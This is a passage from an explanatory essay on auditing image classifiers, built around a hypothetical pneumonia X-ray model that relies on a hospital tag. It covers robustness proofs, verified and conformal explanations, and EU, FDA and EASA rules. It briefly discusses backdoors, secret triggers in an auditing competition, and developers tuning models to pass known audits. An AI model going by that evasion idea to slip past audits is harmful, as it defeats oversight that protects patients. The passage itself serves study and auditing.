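If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers changing any one pixel from black to white, but not two. Spread evenly over a patch of 20 by 40 grey pixels, it allows each pixel to change by about 0.04, or 10 steps out of 255. Adding a hospital tag would be a far larger change. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet test images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5.

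The auditor has to estimate p from a sample. If 688 noisy copies all receive the same label, the auditor can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.99. The guarantee is therefore statistical, although it covers every change within the radius. It applies only to the vote over the noisy copies, so a hospital that runs the original network once per X-ray, without noise, gets no protection from it.

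### Why nobody can prove that a classifier recognizes tumours

Local robustness is easy to write down because it refers only to pixel values, and useful because people agree that a change of two brightness steps doesn't remove a tumour. But if the classifier is wrong about the original image, a robustness proof can show that it is also wrong about every similar image.

A hospital would like to prove that its classifier reports a tumour in every image that contains one. Stating this formally would require a rule that defines which pixel arrays contain a tumour. A correct rule would itself be a perfect tumour detector, so nobody would need the network. If a second network served as the definition, a proof would show only that the two networks agree.

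Researchers have formalized a few kinds of change that occur in the real world. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns tiny movements of a camera in a room, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Its designers used a detailed 3D scan to calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during a movement, and gave the verifier those ranges. Another set uses an image generator to slant handwritten digits. The verifier checks every image the generator can produce within a certain range of settings, so the proof covers real slanted handwriting only as well as the generator imitates it.

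Proofs can still be useful for features that have a known location. A verifier can try to prove that no mark in one patch of the border changes the label of a given X-ray by letting every pixel in the patch take any value and holding the rest fixed. One calculation then covers every possible mark, if the bounds are tight enough over such wide ranges. In the company's network, where the gap between the logits is L + 3T, suppose the patch can move T anywhere between 0 and 1. A pneumonia X-ray with L = 0.5 passes. A tagged one with L = −1 fails because, although its label is correct now, erasing the tag changes it. The auditor can repeat this for 1,000 X-rays, but not for every X-ray the hospital will ever take.

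### Explanations with guarantees

The same programs can check an explanation. A set of pixels is provably sufficient for a label if the label stays the same whatever values the other pixels take within a stated range. Carter and colleagues' search, by contrast, replaced the other pixels with one fixed average. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) constructs such sets by going through the pixels one at a time. For each pixel, a verifier checks whether the label could change if that pixel varied along with those already allowed to vary. If it couldn't, the program allows that pixel to vary too. The pixels that remain fixed form the explanation.

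VeriX worked on small networks for tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and traffic signs. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels requires up to 784 checks, and an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels would require up to 50,176, each on a much larger network.

Even a proven explanation can mislead an auditor who wants to show that a feature has no effect. For example, a tagged X-ray might have L = 4, and varying its lung pixels might move L anywhere between −2 and 5. If the program releases the tag first, the lungs alone guarantee "pneumonia", because 4 + 3T is always positive. If it releases the lungs first, the tag alone guarantees the same label, because L + 3 is always at least 1. Both explanations are correct, but an auditor who saw only the first might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the tag.

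Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, get a weaker, statistical guarantee for larger networks, including versions of ResNet-50. For each image in a calibration set, they use a heatmap to find the highest threshold at which the pixels scoring above it still produce the original label. They then choose one threshold for all new images, low enough that about 90 percent of the calibration images would have kept their label at that threshold or a higher one. If new images come from the same distribution, the selected pixels will include a set that is enough to produce the original label at least 90 percent of the time. Users can choose a different percentage.

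The guarantee is an average over images, so the failures could all fall on one group of patients. Even a method that scored pixels at random could satisfy it by selecting nearly the whole image, so Alkhatib and Lowry compare methods by the size of the sets they return. They describe the sets as sufficient "regardless of the information carried by the excluded features", but their procedure only tests replacing the excluded pixels with a fixed baseline. Adding pixels can sometimes reverse a prediction, so a selection that includes a sufficient set may not produce the original label.

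Understanding a network's mechanism can also make a proof shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that receive a few numbers and output the largest. The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every input, which takes about 17 million runs for four numbers from 0 to 63. Someone who knows how the model compares the numbers can cover many inputs with a single calculation. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

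A proof has to account for the unexplained part of the network, which a list of explained circuits can leave out. Suppose the explained part puts the correct logit ahead by 4, and 100 unexplained terms can each shift the gap by up to 0.05. If the terms are unrelated, they will mostly cancel and typically shift the gap by less than 0.5. Without an explanation of how they behave, the proof has to cover the case where they all reduce the gap, by a total of 5, which is enough to change the answer. Gross and colleagues identify the way such errors add up as a main obstacle to short proofs.

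In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to one-hidden-layer networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input, but it guaranteed an accuracy of 95 percent or more for fewer than half of the networks. Earlier explanations of these networks had seemed plausible, but the researchers couldn't derive any useful bound from them.

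Both tasks have an exact rule for the right answer and few enough inputs to check them all. Pneumonia diagnosis has neither, so even a complete explanation of an X-ray classifier wouldn't let auditors prove its diagnostic accuracy. It might let them prove a claim about pixels, for example that no change to the border can shift the pneumonia logit by more than 0.1.

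## What regulators ask for and what access auditors get

For an X-ray classifier, regulators in the EU and the United States mostly ask the developer for test results and documents that help users interpret the output. They do not require proof that no mark in the border of an image can change a diagnosis.

Users and assessors need different information about a model. A doctor using a pneumonia classifier, for example, needs to know what a score of 0.8 means for one patient and when to distrust it. An assessor deciding whether a company may sell the classifier needs evidence about all the patients whose X-rays it will read. A heatmap of one X-ray might help the doctor, but it gives the assessor almost no information about other patients.

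### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU product safety law. The pneumonia classifier is in the second group because diagnostic software is a medical device and nearly always needs such an assessment.

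In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, the duties for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, reports that the date for systems embedded in products is now 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the 2028 date applies to the X-ray classifier, even if the company sells it as a separate program.

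Article 13 of the 2024 text requires a system to be transparent enough that the organizations using it, such as hospitals, can interpret its output and use it properly. The developer's instructions must state the accuracy found in testing, the foreseeable circumstances that create risks and, where appropriate, the performance for particular groups of people. The instructions need to describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so a classifier without heatmaps can comply.

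Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret the output correctly and override it. They should also stay aware of the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. Only an experiment with doctors can show whether they can do all this. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, explanations did not reduce the harm from biased predictions, so showing doctors a heatmap is poor evidence of effective oversight.

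Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no number. It also requires measures against attacks, including inputs designed to fool the model and tampering with training data. This comes close to a worst-case claim, but taking measures is a much weaker requirement than showing that no attack can succeed.

Article 43 covers conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. Developers of most Annex III systems do this check themselves. For a medical device, a notified body (an independent organization approved by a national authority) checks that the device meets the AI requirements as part of the existing device assessment.

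Article 86 of the Act also gives a person significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system the right to ask the organization that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most diagnostic devices fall outside Annex III, so a patient usually can't use this article to demand an explanation of an X-ray result. Casper and colleagues point out that explanations of automated decisions can entitle people to a remedy. They cite a report from the US standards institute NIST, which stresses that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output. A heatmap that looks the same whether or not the network relies on a tag would fail that standard.

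### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the evidence it wants for AI-enabled medical devices in the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which won't be binding even when final. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), Taylor reports that finishing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months starting in October 2026.

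The FDA wants companies to test a device on data independent of the training data and to give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. It considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also says that the model's developers shouldn't see the test data and that companies should fix the study protocol and statistical analysis in advance. Fixing these in advance is close to Zhao's requirement that an auditor fix the criteria and the decision rule before reaching a verdict.

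Companies should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. For the company's X-ray classifier, results by site would probably show more false alarms among healthy patients at the intensive-care hospital, because the tag adds 3 to their scores. The assessor would know that something was wrong at that hospital, but not that the tag caused it.

The FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" in a subgroup, but doesn't expect enough for a statistically conclusive result unless the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. If a classifier detects 36 of 40 pneumonias on portable X-rays, its sensitivity is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 76 to 97 percent. A subgroup result in a submission can therefore look reassuring even though the classifier might miss nearly a quarter of the cases.

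The FDA warns that models can learn shortcuts, which it calls "spurious learnings", by picking up features peculiar to their study data. It notes that these are hard to identify in complex models. Its main remedy is better and more varied test data, and it doesn't ask companies to show which features a network uses.

The FDA doesn't ask for heatmaps. It says that explainability tools can increase transparency and users' confidence, but could also "significantly mislead users" if developers don't design and validate them well. A company that includes such a tool should test it. The FDA mainly uses "transparency" to mean clear communication about a device's design and performance, for example on a label that describes the training data, the results and the known limitations. It mentions evidence that such information more than doubles people's willingness to use a device. This is a weak argument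 that the information improves safety, since people may also become more willing to use a device they shouldn't.

The technical description should be detailed enough for a competent practitioner to produce "an equivalent model". This would help a reviewer understand how the company built the network, but not what the network relies on. D'Amour and colleagues showed that one training procedure can produce models that score equally well in testing but behave differently on other data.

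An error rate can also change after approval. The FDA recommends monitoring, but it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that enter the market through a 510(k), the route for products substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Developers also change their models. The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers changes that a company plans in advance. The draft asks companies to assess any differences between the version they tested and the one they release.

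Regulators can set binding requirements through special controls, which are rules for one type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) describes an order that codifies special controls for software that analyses images from a swallowed capsule camera. These controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

### Aviation and the limits of testing

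The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal prepares the industry for two levels of AI, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems collaborate with them. These levels describe a system's authority. EASA also bases the assurance it requires on a system's effect on safety, as it does for conventional systems, according to a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

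Conventional aviation software has explicit assurance levels, and the most demanding applies where a failure could be catastrophic. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone could not establish this rate, because 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers therefore also rely on redundant systems, independent monitors and strict control of the development process.

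For machine learning, EASA's guidance adds "learning assurance", which means planned checks on the data, the training and the resulting model. It also uses an operational design domain, which defines the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the domain might specify the distance, weather and light. Specifying these conditions makes a coverage claim easier to state than it is for pneumonia, although a formal rule for what counts as a runway would still be hard to write.

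EASA treats explainability as a separate topic. It distinguishes the explanations that pilots need during a flight, when they may have only seconds to read them, from those that engineers and investigators need before or after it. The specifications are still a proposal, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect them to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

### Matching the rules to the claims

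| Requirement | Kind of claim | Evidence that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: stated accuracy | Rate | A test on a sample of the intended patients; an explanation can't replace it |
| EU: human oversight | Rate, about users: how often they catch a wrong output | An experiment with users, with explanations if the product includes them |
| EU: robustness and security | Partly worst-case | Attack tests; a formal proof for narrowly defined changes |
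| EU: explanation of a decision, Annex III only | Existence: these factors affected this decision | A faithful explanation, ideally confirmed by changing the input |
| FDA: performance overall and by subgroup | Rate | Independent test data with confidence intervals |
| FDA: any explanation tool in the product | Rate, about users: how often the tool misleads them | A test with the intended users |
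| EASA: learning assurance | Rate and worst-case, within the stated domain | Tests, records of the development process, and proofs where they are feasible |

A company can meet all of these requirements without showing that its network ignores a particular cue. For example, good results at several sites can satisfy the FDA's performance recommendations even if nobody has established that the network ignores the hospital tag.

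### How much access assessors get

The AI Act's 2024 text lets notified bodies examine the training, validation and test data where relevant. If the developer's tests don't satisfy them, they must run their own. They can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient, and they must give reasons for the request.

Casper and colleagues would give auditors such access much sooner. They argue that an auditor limited to black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which ones the auditor thinks of. Such tests easily miss backdoors and other unusual failures. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. With the weights and gradients, an auditor can search for failures directly and study parts of the system separately.

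Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 lobbying on a draft of the AI Act as an example of the opposing view. Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

Google's position is reasonable for error rates, which auditors can measure with only black-box access. A neural network's source code also reveals little about what the network learned, which is stored in the weights. The argument fails for backdoors and worst-case claims, because the inputs that cause the failure may never appear in a sample. But even full access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find those inputs. In the competition that Casper helped organize, the two teams that named all four secret triggers also had a clean network for comparison.

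Companies may refuse to give auditors access because they want to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model through a controlled system but can't copy its parameters. This would be enough to make heatmaps, search for adversarial images or test a sparse autoencoder's features.

In practice, outside auditors have usually had less access. Casper and colleagues report that, as far as was publicly known in early 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary AI systems involved black-box access and limited documentation. When DeGrave and colleagues audited dermatology classifiers, some developers declined to share their networks. Under the draft still current in October 2026, FDA reviewers should receive a detailed description of the model, its data and the company's tests. A hospital can expect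 much less information because the public summary leaves out trade secrets, but it can still test the product on its own X-rays.

### Validation or explanation in medicine

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors shouldn't rely on explanations to judge individual predictions. A heatmap can highlight the part of a lung that influenced a diagnosis without showing what about it mattered. The doctor then has to guess, and often assumes that the network responded to what a doctor would look for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including tests at other hospitals, and compare AI to drugs that doctors use safely without fully understanding how they work. They still see a role for explanation methods in developing and auditing models.

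Others think medicine needs explanations. Amann and colleagues argued in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) that omitting them threatens core ethical values in medicine, such as patients' autonomy. Rudin shares the distrust of explanations added to a black box, but concludes that developers should build interpretable models.

The experiments with clinicians mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues on individual predictions, since adding explanations to the predictions brought little measurable benefit. That result doesn't refute Amann and colleagues' ethical argument, because a patient may be owed reasons even if those reasons don't improve the diagnosis. But an unfaithful heatmap wouldn't give the patient the real reasons.

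The comparison with drugs is weaker. A classifier's output may depend on which company made the hospital's scanner, while a drug's effect normally doesn't, so a successful trial at one group of hospitals is less reliable evidence that a classifier will work at others. Validation can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of recognizing a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. An auditor could expose that shortcut by testing the classifier separately on untreated patients, but would first need a reason to suspect the tube, which a heatmap might provide.
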